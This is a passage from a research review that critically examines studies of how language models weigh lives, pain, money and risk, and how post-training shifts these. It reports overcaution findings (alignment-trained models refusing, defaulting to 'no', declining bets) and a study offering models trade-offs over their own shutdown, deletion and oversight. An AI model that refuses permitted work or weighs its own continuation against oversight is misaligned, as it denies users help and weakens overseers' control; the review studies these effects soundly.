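Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether 22 models would break a moral rule more readily when given stronger reasons to do so. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each scenario. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with someone close, such as a family member.

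Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule. The table gives the average increase in the probability of doing so, in percentage points, on the 108 scenarios that had all three variations:

| Model size | Benefits spelled out | Vivid suffering | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion parameters | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Over 100 billion | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

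Some capable models even reversed their decisions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were very decisive about the original scenarios, but often switched sides when the researchers added consequences or emotional detail. Few of their original answers were close to 50%, so indecision can't explain the reversals.

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to all three variations increases with scale. The table supports this for vivid suffering and for people close to the decision-maker. For consequences, small and large models differ by about one percentage point, much less than the typical spread among the small models. The two larger groups probably also contain only a few models each.

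The variations don't test numerical scope either, because the researchers kept the number of people fixed. A model could respond strongly to the phrase "to prevent greater loss of life" and still treat ten deaths and a thousand deaths alike. If anything, the effects that grow most clearly with model size are those of features that make people less likely to decide by the number of lives. In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the scenarios, replacing a stranger with someone close produced the largest shift (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits the smallest (8.3 points).

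Evidence about money doesn't suggest that leading models have steeper valuations either. In Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues' gambles, the valuations of two leading models seemed to flatten more at high stakes than those of two smaller open models. The models were few and trained very differently, so this is only a reason not to assume that scope sensitivity grows with size.

A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could ask Qwen2.5 models of each size to choose between different numbers of lives and a fixed set of other outcomes, then compare how much each tenfold increase in lives shifts the models' choices. As with the ladders, the fixed outcomes would have to be close in value to the lives at stake.

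### Costs and pains that grow in steps

Harm can also grow in intensity while the number of victims stays the same. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told models to imagine that scoring points came with a pain penalty, or that giving up points came with a pleasure reward, and varied the intensity. The models in this early test responded in several ways:

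- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each had at least one trade-off in which most answers switched away from maximizing points once the pain or pleasure passed a threshold.
- Llama 3.1 405B showed some gradual response to intensity.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain ahead of points at every intensity, but tended to put points ahead of pleasure.

A model can switch suddenly from taking points to avoiding pain even if the badness it assigns to pain rises smoothly. If the points are worth a fixed amount, a decisive model will take them until the pain outweighs them and then stop. A noisier model with the same valuations will switch gradually. Llama and GPT-4o might therefore differ in how decisive they are rather than in how they value pain.

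The flat responses of the Gemini and PaLM models are also ambiguous. The models may have ignored the intensity of the pain, or they may have treated even the mildest pain as worse than losing the points. Raising the number of points would distinguish the two. A model that values pain by degrees should accept mild pain for enough points and severe pain only for more. The intensity at which it switches for each number of points would show how its valuation of pain changes with intensity. A model that ignores intensity would require the same number of points for any pain.

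In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) studied costs that only an AI could face, rather than pain. They offered eight models trade-offs involving fewer GPUs (the chips that run them), restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, oversight and leisure time. They analysed the 48 combinations of model and cost using logistic regression and a classification of the models' behaviour. According to the summary in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), they found that most models lack unified preference structures. This is some evidence against assuming that the orderly utilities in the 500-outcome study extend to every subject. It is weaker evidence about how models value lives, because people have written far more about how bad deaths are than about how bad it is for a language model to lose GPUs.

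Everyday inconvenience is useful as a test because money and time both come in exact amounts. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes experiments in which models put a price on walking a certain distance or waiting a certain time, and presents them as evidence that models can have decision boundaries, points at which they stop accepting an offer. Some of the boundaries in such tests were bizarre. Models could accept €1 for a ten-hour wait, or turn down €1,000 for no wait at all. A flat valuation of time might explain the first answer, but no valuation that counts money as good can explain the second. Small changes to the prompt, such as putting the question in the first person, could also change the decision considerably.

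### A described victim and a statistical group

People often give more to help one person whose story they know than to help a group they know only as a statistic. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. It's closely related to scope neglect, as the formula for exchange rates shows. If a name and a story add Δb to the value of saving someone, that person outweighs a group of up to exp(Δb/a) anonymous people, so the same Δb outweighs more lives when a, the response to numbers, is smaller. With Δb at 0.5, one described child would outweigh one other child if a is 1, but twelve if a is 0.2.

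*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a preprint under review, reports that alignment and reasoning amplify the effect in language models. One might have expected them to weaken it, since a model that reasons has an opportunity to count. The result may arise because people who rate answers reward warmth towards a person in distress more reliably than arithmetic about groups. A model could then learn to respond to stories without changing how it responds to numbers.

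Sauter and Schirmer ran a similar test, but they described the same victims more vividly instead of setting one victim against a group. Closed models, which probably receive more safety training, shifted by 7.7 percentage points on average and open ones by 5.8, but the spread within each category was about 3 points. Turning on reasoning made only a marginal difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning has a general amplifying effect. Both findings could still be true if reasoning affects how a model divides money between causes but not whether it breaks a moral rule.

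An experiment would have to vary both the number of victims and whether they come with a story to separate the two effects. It could describe one, ten or a thousand victims, each with and without a story. If training raises the value a model places on the story, the gap in valuation between the two versions should grow by a similar amount at every group size. Valuations should instead rise less with the number of victims, with or without a story, if training makes the model less sensitive to numbers.

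Training can alter such responses even when model size stays the same. Three of Sauter and Schirmer's models, Mistral 7B Instruct, Zephyr 7B and OpenHermes 2.5, began as the same 7-billion-parameter base model and received different fine-tuning. Zephyr and OpenHermes were more decisive than Mistral Instruct about the original scenarios but reversed their decisions more often when the context changed.

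## Training a 7-billion-parameter model to be harmless, helpful and honest

Zephyr and OpenHermes share a base model, so the differences between them must come from fine-tuning, but their developers used different data and it's hard to tell which part of the fine-tuning caused the differences. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned copies of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model themselves, using examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, or all three together. They then measured how willing each copy was to take financial risks. They conclude that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow human values, makes it risk-averse.

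The copies have the same size, architecture and pre-training text, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Released products usually differ in all three. The design lacks a copy trained on a similar number of examples on an unrelated topic, such as cooking. Without that control, a change could come from the content of the examples or from fine-tuning a small model on very little text. Each kind of training also produced only one copy. Asking that copy the same question 100 times measures how random its answers are, but doesn't show whether another round of training would have turned out differently.

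Ouyang, Yun and Zheng posted the earlier version of these results in 2024 as *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, which surveyed 30 models. The 2025 version surveyed 50, added tasks, replaced the main gamble and repeated the training on four other models, and some of its findings differ from the earlier ones.

### The training examples

The examples come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. There are 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. One question asks how to download a file from a UNIX terminal. The good answer gives a command, and the bad one suggests using a web browser. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. In 2024 they suggested that a safety bias in the reward function might explain the results, but supervised fine-tuning has no reward function.

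On held-out questions, the starting model picked the good answer 56% of the time for harmlessness, 50% for helpfulness and 47% for honesty. The copy trained on everything scored 100%, 95% and 100%. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the starting model may not have been able to do the task. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had some safety training, scored only 52% on harmlessness before the researchers fine-tuned it. Part of the apparent improvement in ethics therefore probably came from learning how to answer this type of question.

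It's also unclear which model they started from. The 2025 version of the paper names Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, while the 2024 version names a variant from OpenPipe, the company whose platform they used for training. Yet both versions report the same accuracy on these questions and the same scores on thousands of company transcripts, which two different models would be very unlikely to produce. Neither of the named models is strictly a base model.

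### Asking 50 models about risk

The 2024 survey asked each model whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. It then gave the model $10 and asked how much it would bet, with an even chance of doubling or losing the bet. Average bets ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for a small Baichuan model.

This gamble is a poor measure of risk aversion because its average gain is zero. An agent with the expected-utility property would stake nothing if risk-averse and everything if risk-loving, and would have no preference among stakes if risk-neutral. A model that stakes $3 therefore isn't showing mild risk aversion in that sense.

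In 2025 the researchers switched to a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. The prompt is ambiguous about whether the winnings include the returned stake. If not, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average; if so, it loses 17.5 cents. In the new version, models also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, choose among six gambles, and divide money between a stock fund and Treasury bonds.

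Ouyang and colleagues report that models have stable "risk personas" across tasks. How models describe themselves is somewhat related to what they choose, but there are striking exceptions. Zephyr 7B called itself risk-averse 99% of the time, yet it rated its willingness to take risks at 8.11 on average, the highest of any model. Gemma 2 9B staked nothing on the gamble but put about 70% of its money into stocks.

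Model size made little difference. In the researchers' regression, each additional 100 billion parameters was associated with a rating about 0.4 points lower, and size had no reliable relationship with choices in either the main gamble or the six-option menu. The researchers assigned 200 billion parameters to models of unknown size. Models that ranked as safer on Enkrypt AI's public leaderboard tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained less than a tenth of the variation.

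### What changed after training

| Examples used in training | Calls itself risk-averse (2024) | Stake out of $10 on the even bet (2024) | Calls itself risk-averse (2025) | Own willingness to take risks, 0–10 (2025) | Share in stocks, 0–10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | $6.98 | 39% | 6.28 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 0% | $5.00 | 100% | 6.27 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 1% | $4.98 | 100% | 7.02 | 6.92 |
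| Honest | 33% | $4.62 | 100% | 6.03 | 6.26 |
| All three | 98% | $1.82 | 100% | 4.05 | 3.49 |

The percentages exclude refusals. The combined copy became more cautious on every measure in both the 2024 and 2025 versions. Results for the copies trained on one trait are much less consistent. In the 2024 version, the harmless copy and the helpful copy nearly always answered that they were risk-neutral, but in the 2025 version they always answered that they were risk-averse. The researchers had reworded the question between versions. The 2024 wording instructed the model to answer as an investor and not as a language model.

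In the 2025 fine-tuning results, none of the Mistral model's 100 answers before fine-tuning described it as risk-neutral, and 54 described it as risk-loving. In the survey of 50 models, the answers from what should be the same model were risk-neutral 54% of the time and risk-loving only 4%. Answers to the direct question are therefore weak evidence of how much training changed the model.

### When the stakes grow

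Ouyang and colleagues repeated the gamble with $100 and $1,000. This bears on scope sensitivity, because the shape of an agent's utility function determines how its stake should change as it gets richer. The linear, logarithmic and capped agents from the start of this reference make a useful comparison, if they now value dollars and own nothing but the endowment. The table gives the share each would stake, assuming that the winnings come on top of the stake:

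| Endowment | Linear agent | Logarithmic agent | Capped agent | Mistral before training | Mistral after combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | 6% | 59% | 57% | 10.5% |
| $100 | 100% | 6% | 6% | 59% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 6% | 0.6% | 59% | 0% |

Before training, Mistral staked almost the same share of its wealth each time. An agent with utility w^0.88, where w is its wealth, would do the same. This utility function is nearly linear and has no upper bound.

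The stock-and-bond task implies something quite different. Economists measure how sharply such curves bend with a number called relative risk aversion, or γ, which is 0 for the linear agent, 1 for the logarithmic agent and 0.12 for the curve above. Any curve of this family with γ above 1 has a ceiling. A standard approximation for the best share to hold in stocks is

share = (average return on stocks − return on bonds) / (γ × variance of stock returns)

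The prompt gave average returns of 9.08% and 4.25%, and a standard deviation of 17.93% for stocks. Mistral's stock share of 58% before training implies a γ of about 2.6, and its share of 35% after combined training implies about 4.3. The untrained model's answers therefore fit a curve with a ceiling in one task and without one in the other. Neither curve is a good candidate for its real valuation of money, and since the ceiling was never well defined, training can't have moved it.

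The combined copy staked about $1 from the smaller endowment and nothing from the larger one, whereas the capped agent would stake $5.95 from each. If the bet is favourable, an agent with a smooth utility curve should always stake at least a little, because any smooth curve is almost straight over small amounts. A model that stakes zero every time has either treated the bet as unfavourable or learned something like a rule against gambling.

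In the 2024 results, by contrast, the combined copy staked a smaller share of $10 on the even bet (18%) than of $100 (31%) or $500 (28%). In the 2025 version, the share it put in stocks hardly changed with the amount. Mikaelson and colleagues suggested that training for caution might explain why leading models become more risk-averse at high stakes. These experiments don't settle whether it does, because the results depend on the task.

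The researchers argue that risk preferences are stable across stakes because the ranking of models stays similar. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model halved the share it staked when the stakes rose, so a stable ranking is little evidence about the models' sensitivity to scope. Individual models could also be erratic. In the 2024 survey, Llama 2 70B staked 7% of $10, 50% of $100 and 1% of $500.

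### Telling the model to love risk

The researchers repeated the tasks after telling each copy of the model that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. If training had only changed the model's default attitude to risk, such an instruction should be able to change it back.

The instruction to be risk-loving raised the combined copy's own rating from 4.05 to 6.22, almost the starting model's 6.28. Its share in stocks rose only from 3.49 to 3.92, recovering about a fifth of the drop. Its stake on the gamble fell from $1.05 without the instruction to nothing with it. In the 2024 version of the paper, the stake on the even bet also fell, from $1.82 to $0.99.

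Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias that prompts can't easily override. This fits the results for the combined copy but not the harmless one, which staked $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it. The starting model staked $8.76 and $1.78 under the same instructions, so harmlessness training made Mistral follow them more closely.

The combined and honest copies always chose option B, whether they were told to seek risk or avoid it. The six options ranged from a certain $28 (option A) to an even chance of $2 or $70 (option F), and a very risk-averse agent should choose A. Shuffling the options would show whether these copies were choosing that gamble or just the letter B.

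### Forecasts from earnings calls

The last experiment used 9,348 transcripts of calls in which large American companies discussed their results with investors between 2015 and 2019. The researchers split each transcript into chunks and asked every copy how the company planned to change its capital spending (on things like buildings and equipment). A substantial increase scored 1, a substantial decrease scored −1, and "no change" and "no information" both scored 0.

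The average score was 0.124 for the starting model, 0.050 for the harmless copy, 0.043 for the helpful one, 0.009 for the honest one and 0.001 for the combined one. The researchers describe this decline as growing caution that could lead to severe underinvestment.

But the question is about what a company plans to do, so the answer depends on belief, not willingness to take risks. An overly pessimistic forecaster would predict cuts and score below zero. Many chunks of a long call probably don't mention capital spending, and the right answer for those is "no information". Some of the fall could therefore come from models no longer inventing increases.

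The forecasts support this for the copies trained on a single trait. The difference in actual spending two quarters later associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in scores was nearly three times as large for the harmless copy as for the starting model. The combined copy's scores had no significant relationship with later spending. At least half of its transcripts scored exactly zero, so it may have been giving the same answer to almost everything.

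### Values, self-description or damage

The helpful copy shows the change in self-description most clearly. It always called itself risk-averse, yet it rated itself more willing to take risks than the starting model did and put more money into stocks. Learning to sound like a careful assistant would be enough to produce the label, but it can't fully explain the combined copy's results, because that copy's choices also became more cautious.

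The combined training also appears to have damaged the model. Its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%, and its score on judging the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect on abilities as minimal, with sentiment as an exception. The damage was uneven, since scores on logic and common sense held up. Still, a model that has become worse at reading questions might well default to answering "0" and "B".

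The best evidence that the training did no damage comes from the 2024 version of the stock-and-bond task. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced long-run average returns with returns from recessions, the combined copy cut its share in stocks from 35% to 4%, while the starting model cut its share only from 50% to 43%. Stocks tend to do badly in recessions, so the combined copy seems to have used the figures and responded more sensibly.

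The hardest explanation to support is that training changed how the model values money. If it had, the model's choices would fit one new, more sharply bent curve, but the combined copy's choices don't fit any single curve. A learned habit of avoiding anything that looks like gambling, together with some loss of ability, explains more of the results. The harmlessness examples teach the model to decline requests, and staking nothing is a way of declining.

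### Larger and newer models

Ouyang and colleagues also gave the combined training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Across these and Mistral, they estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but they come from five models, so the estimate is based on only five changes in ethics scores. For the four new models, the percentages match fractions of the full sets of 58, 59 and 61 questions, which suggests that the test included training questions.

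Only GPT-4o could have shown whether the effect occurs in large, heavily post-trained models. Its average ethics score fell from 94% to 92% after training, and its attitude to risk hardly changed. These results are consistent with the researchers' claim but don't test it, because the training never made GPT-4o more aligned by their measure.

More alignment doesn't always make newer models more cautious. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, OpenAI's newer models moved closer to risk neutrality, although OpenAI probably didn't give them less safety training, while Claude Opus 5 stayed more cautious than its rivals. Developers' post-training choices can apparently make models more or less cautious, and 178 examples are a small sample of what those choices involve.

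## What instruction tuning, safety training and direct training on preferences change

Post-training can change which answers a model will give at all, how decisively it answers, and which outcomes it ranks higher. Only a change in ranking is clearly a change in values, but the other two can look just like one. A model that answers differently after training, like the Mistral copy that stopped betting, therefore hasn't necessarily changed its values.

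Suppose researchers put one dilemma to a model in 100 different wordings. Choosing A breaks a rule to save five people, and choosing B keeps the rule. The table gives the model's answers before training and three possible sets of answers afterwards:

| Version of the model | Chooses A | Chooses B | Refuses | A's share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% |
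| Refuses selectively | 15 | 45 | 40 | 25% |
| More decisive | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| New ranking | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% |

The selective version refuses in 40 of the 55 wordings where it would have chosen A. Researchers who discarded refusals would find that support for breaking the rule had fallen so sharply that the ranking seemed almost to have reversed. The decisive version still prefers A after training, but its average has moved by 40 points.

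### Refusals, disclaimers and labels

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* recorded how often four early chat models chose one of the two outcomes in self-driving car dilemmas. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always, and Llama 2 only about 80% of the time. For example, if Llama 2 had saved the larger group in 70% of the dilemmas where it made a choice, its rate across all the dilemmas could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on what it would have chosen in the rest.

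Researchers can ask again when a model won't answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking them to choose. This supplies the missing answers, but they come from a different prompt than the others. The disclaimer itself is weak evidence that a model has no preferences, because post-training can teach a model to give it regardless of what the model would choose when asked again.

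Another solution is to write both answers in advance and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The model then can't refuse, and researchers can score a base model the same way. But a heavily safety-trained model may assign both answers very low probabilities, in which case the comparison is between two answers it would almost never write.

Even a model that always answers can be responding to the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. If tuning teaches a model to favour one label, researchers comparing it with the base model could mistake that habit for a moral view.

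Decisiveness may also come from training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude co share moral values*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues found that most early models gave uncertain answers in morally ambiguous scenarios. PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude showed clear preferences even in these scenarios, and largely agreed with one another. The researchers attributed the agreement to training on human preferences. But these commercial models differed from the others in many ways, so comparing a base model with its own tuned version would give better evidence.

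### The certainty effect before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) made such comparisons in three model families. One test measured the certainty effect with choices like the earlier one between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The score was how much more often a model chose the smaller prize when it was certain than when all the chances were a quarter as large. A model that chose the smaller prize 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would score 0.20. An agent with the expected-utility property scores 0 however risk-averse it is, because dividing all the chances by four doesn't change which option it prefers.

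They also tested *belief bias*, in which a conclusion's believability affects judgments of whether the argument is logically valid. The column below shows how much more readily models recognised an invalid argument when its conclusion was unbelievable than when its conclusion was about invented things such as "zint".

| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
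|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci → DaVinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

DaVinci-002, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF, had a certainty score of 0.24, between DaVinci and DaVinci-003. However, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 belong to the GPT-3.5 generation, so the original DaVinci may not be their exact base. Results were less consistent for the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly worse product shifts choices between two others. When the decoy favoured the cheaper product, Flan-T5 scored 0.20 and its base version −0.15, and the two Mistral versions scored −0.03 and −0.05.

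The certainty scores suggest that tuning moves models further from expected utility, but in the ladder experiment the post-trained version of GLM-4.5 was far more consistent than its base model. These results are compatible because a model can have a stable order of preferences and still give certainty extra weight.

But a base model could score 0 without following expected utility. Itzhak and colleagues showed the options in every order, so a model that always picked the first one would choose the certain prize half the time in both conditions and score 0. The base models' belief scores were also close to 0, as we would expect if they were hardly responding to the content of the questions. The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, comparing the probabilities of possible answers for the base models but using the text that the tuned models wrote.

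Greater decisiveness could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model values the gamble 0.05 more than the smaller prize when neither prize is certain, and 0.05 less when the smaller prize is certain. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, making the smaller prize certain raises its share of choices only from 48% to 52%, for a score of 0.04. If the noise falls to 0.05 and the preference for certainty stays the same, the share rises from 16% to 84%, for a score of 0.68.

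Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning either introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. To help distinguish the two, researchers could lower the guaranteed $3,000 until the model switches to the gamble, and compare the switching point before and after tuning. More decisive answers would make the switch sharper, but only a change in preferences should change the amount at which it happens.

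### A preference for inaction and a habit of saying no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome. In their first study, they compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a second bias that people didn't share, a tendency to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased.

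404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a bias toward answering "no". In it, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also answers "no" when asked whether to stay on the call. The article lists the tested models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

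Asking both whether to act and whether to hold back separates omission bias from a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a model answers "no" to 90% of questions about whether to act and to 70% of questions about whether to hold back. It then favours inaction in 90% of cases with the first wording and 30% with the second. The average of 60% indicates a mild omission bias, and the bias towards "no" accounts for the 30-point difference between each figure and that average. Researchers who used only the first wording would report a very strong preference for inaction.

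To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for use as a chatbot. Centaur makes the design stronger than a before-and-after comparison because it helps to separate the effect of chatbot training from that of fine-tuning in general. The Mistral experiment on risk had no such control.

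Safety training that rewards refusal could explain a habit of saying "no". But the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had gone through every stage of its post-training, so the comparison can't show whether safety training, instruction tuning or some other stage was responsible.

### How the wording of training text affects a stance

Researchers can get better evidence about causes by training models themselves and changing one feature of the data. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on sets of 100 short passages about animal welfare. For each of ten features, such as explicit moral vocabulary, they trained some copies on passages that had the feature and others on matched passages that didn't. They repeated every condition with five random seeds, for a total of 200 fine-tuned models, which shows whether an effect is larger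 than the variation between training runs.

The test had 50 questions, each with two answers written in advance. One answer supported animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. A model's score was the difference in average log-probability per token between the two answers. Both base models favoured the welfare answer on 48 of the 50, so they had this stance before any post-training.

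Llama's score was 0.774 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.891 after training on passages with moral vocabulary, but fell to about 0.72 after training on the matched passages without it. Confident claims made the largest difference, with copies trained on them scoring 0.192 higher than copies trained on the matched passages, but still below the original score. Much of the training therefore weakened a stance that Llama already had, by an amount that depended on the wording. Brazilek and Dunn also cite work in which training for helpfulness weakened a compassionate stance towards animals that earlier training had instilled.

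Most of the positive effects were smaller in Mistral 7B. The effect of confident claims was 0.013, compared with 0.192 in the smaller model, though the effect of describing severe harm was about the same in both. The same number of examples may therefore affect a larger model less.

Style could explain some of the measured change. The welfare answers take a firm position, while the alternatives tend to weigh one thing against another. Fine-tuning on assertive text could make assertive answers more probable, whatever their position. Brazilek and Dunn matched the two answers closely in animal-welfare vocabulary, but not in tone. A second set of questions, in which the welfare answer is the hedged one, would show how much of the effect remains.

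### Retraining a model on a simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model directly on preferences to try to rewrite its utilities. They wanted it to match the opinion of a citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question. They simulated the citizens with Llama 3.3 70B, drawing each citizen's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state from US census data and assigning a party at random.

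Six simulated citizens voted on each forced choice. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct so that the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" would match the vote. If p is the share of citizens who chose A, training minimises

loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

With four votes for A and two for B, this loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. The training therefore affects how decisively the model chooses between options as well as how it ranks them. A second term in the loss penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary instructions, to protect its other abilities.

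The 373 outcomes yielded 10,196 training questions and 2,550 test questions. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards, so the number of disagreements fell by about two thirds.

Six votes are a noisy measure of what the simulated population prefers. If 60% of that population favours A, six randomly chosen citizens will produce a majority for B 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time, so a score of 90.6% may be close to the best possible.

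#### Whether the new preferences transfer

Mazeika and colleagues divided the data by question, so the test questions were new but most of the outcomes in them had already appeared in training. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so a model could score well by learning roughly where each of the 373 outcomes belongs in the assembly's ranking, without learning anything about how the assembly would judge a new outcome.

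The evidence for broader transfer comes from a separate set of 150 policy proposals. On a two-dimensional map of political preferences, the retrained model's political bias was visibly smaller. This is encouraging, but the main list of outcomes also includes policies, such as a national carbon tax, and the paper doesn't rule out overlap between the two sets. Holding out 100 outcomes entirely and measuring accuracy on pairs of them would test transfer directly.

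Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often the model named its highest-utility option in open-ended answers. It did so in 36.6% of answers before training and 30.0% after. They interpret this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. Alternatively, its open-ended answers may have barely changed, and many of its old top options may have stayed on top under the new utilities. Counting only the questions on which training changed the top option would help distinguish these explanations.

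Because the assembly is simulated, the method is also a kind of distillation. The 8-billion-parameter model learned a 70-billion-parameter model's predictions of what Americans want, and real Americans might have voted differently. In the published procedure, the simulated citizens vote without discussing the question, although deliberation is the main reason for using an assembly.

### Side effects on other values

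Training a model on one preference may unintentionally change others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) looked for such effects using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and hedonism. They generated 264 everyday scenes and paired each with actions that express or suppress a value. In one breakfast scene, pouring plenty of maple syrup on the pancakes expresses hedonism, while going without coffee to feed the children suppresses it.

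Models judged each action on a five-point scale, which Chen and Shen rescaled to run from −1 to 1. *Gain* is how far an intervention moves the average score of the value it targets. The *tax* is how strongly changes in different values correlate across the test data. If judgments of security and tradition shift in the same scenes, those shifts contribute to the tax.

Most of the interventions were prompts with two, four or eight examples of decisions that favoured or opposed a value. Some worked much better than others. With eight examples, prompts opposing hedonism produced a gain of 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but 0.06 in GPT-4o mini, and prompts opposing stimulation backfired in GPT-4o mini.

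Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3 4B Instruct to give less weight to power, and measured it at six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Checkpoint | Gain, DPO | Tax, DPO | Gain, supervised | Tax, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
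| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

DPO had nearly all of its effect by checkpoint 120, when the gain was equivalent to about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Further training didn't increase the gain, and the tax was highest at the end. This suggests that stopping early would have been better, but the evidence is from only one training run. Supervised fine-tuning worsened the score by 0.081 at checkpoint 40, and its gains at later checkpoints were close to zero. Chen and Shen write that it achieved higher gain with a modest tax, which is inconsistent with these figures.

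The tax is also difficult to interpret. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in every prompting experiment in the main comparison, whether the gain was 0.02 or 0.83. The formula as printed can't give a result below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If the reported score is instead the typical correlation between two different values, a score of 0.12 would mean that changes in one value explain less than 2% of the variation in another. If Chen and Shen calculated the correlations across the 80 or so test scenes, unrelated changes would produce values of around 0.1 by chance.

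Some results are harder to attribute to chance. Conformity, tradition and security often scored highest under several interventions. These values were also more likely to move towards the ends of the rating scale, which Chen and Shen treat as a sign of risk. But a model that had only become more decisive would also give more extreme ratings.

If training lowered the score for tradition by the same amount in every scene, a correlation would miss this side effect, because a constant change doesn't correlate with anything. Chen and Shen define a measure that would catch it, the average change in another value divided by the gain in the target. If security were the target and rose by 0.2 while tradition fell by 0.1, the measure would be −0.5 for tradition.

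*LLMs as Machini Moralis* describes fine-tuning on small datasets built from two economic utility functions. One counts only the agent's own payoff, and the other also accounts for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Each dataset shifted the model's behaviour towards that of the corresponding agent. The researchers then examined dilemmas about autonomous vehicles and pricing in competitive markets. As a beneficial side effect, the training also improved scores on standard safety tests, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and avoidance of needless refusals.

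### Risk attitude as a setting

Developers can also train a model so that users can adjust its attitude to risk after training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* by changing the objective of RLHF. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward of all a model's responses, whereas their version maximises *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average reward of the lowest-reward fraction α of responses. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α falls, the worst responses count for more.

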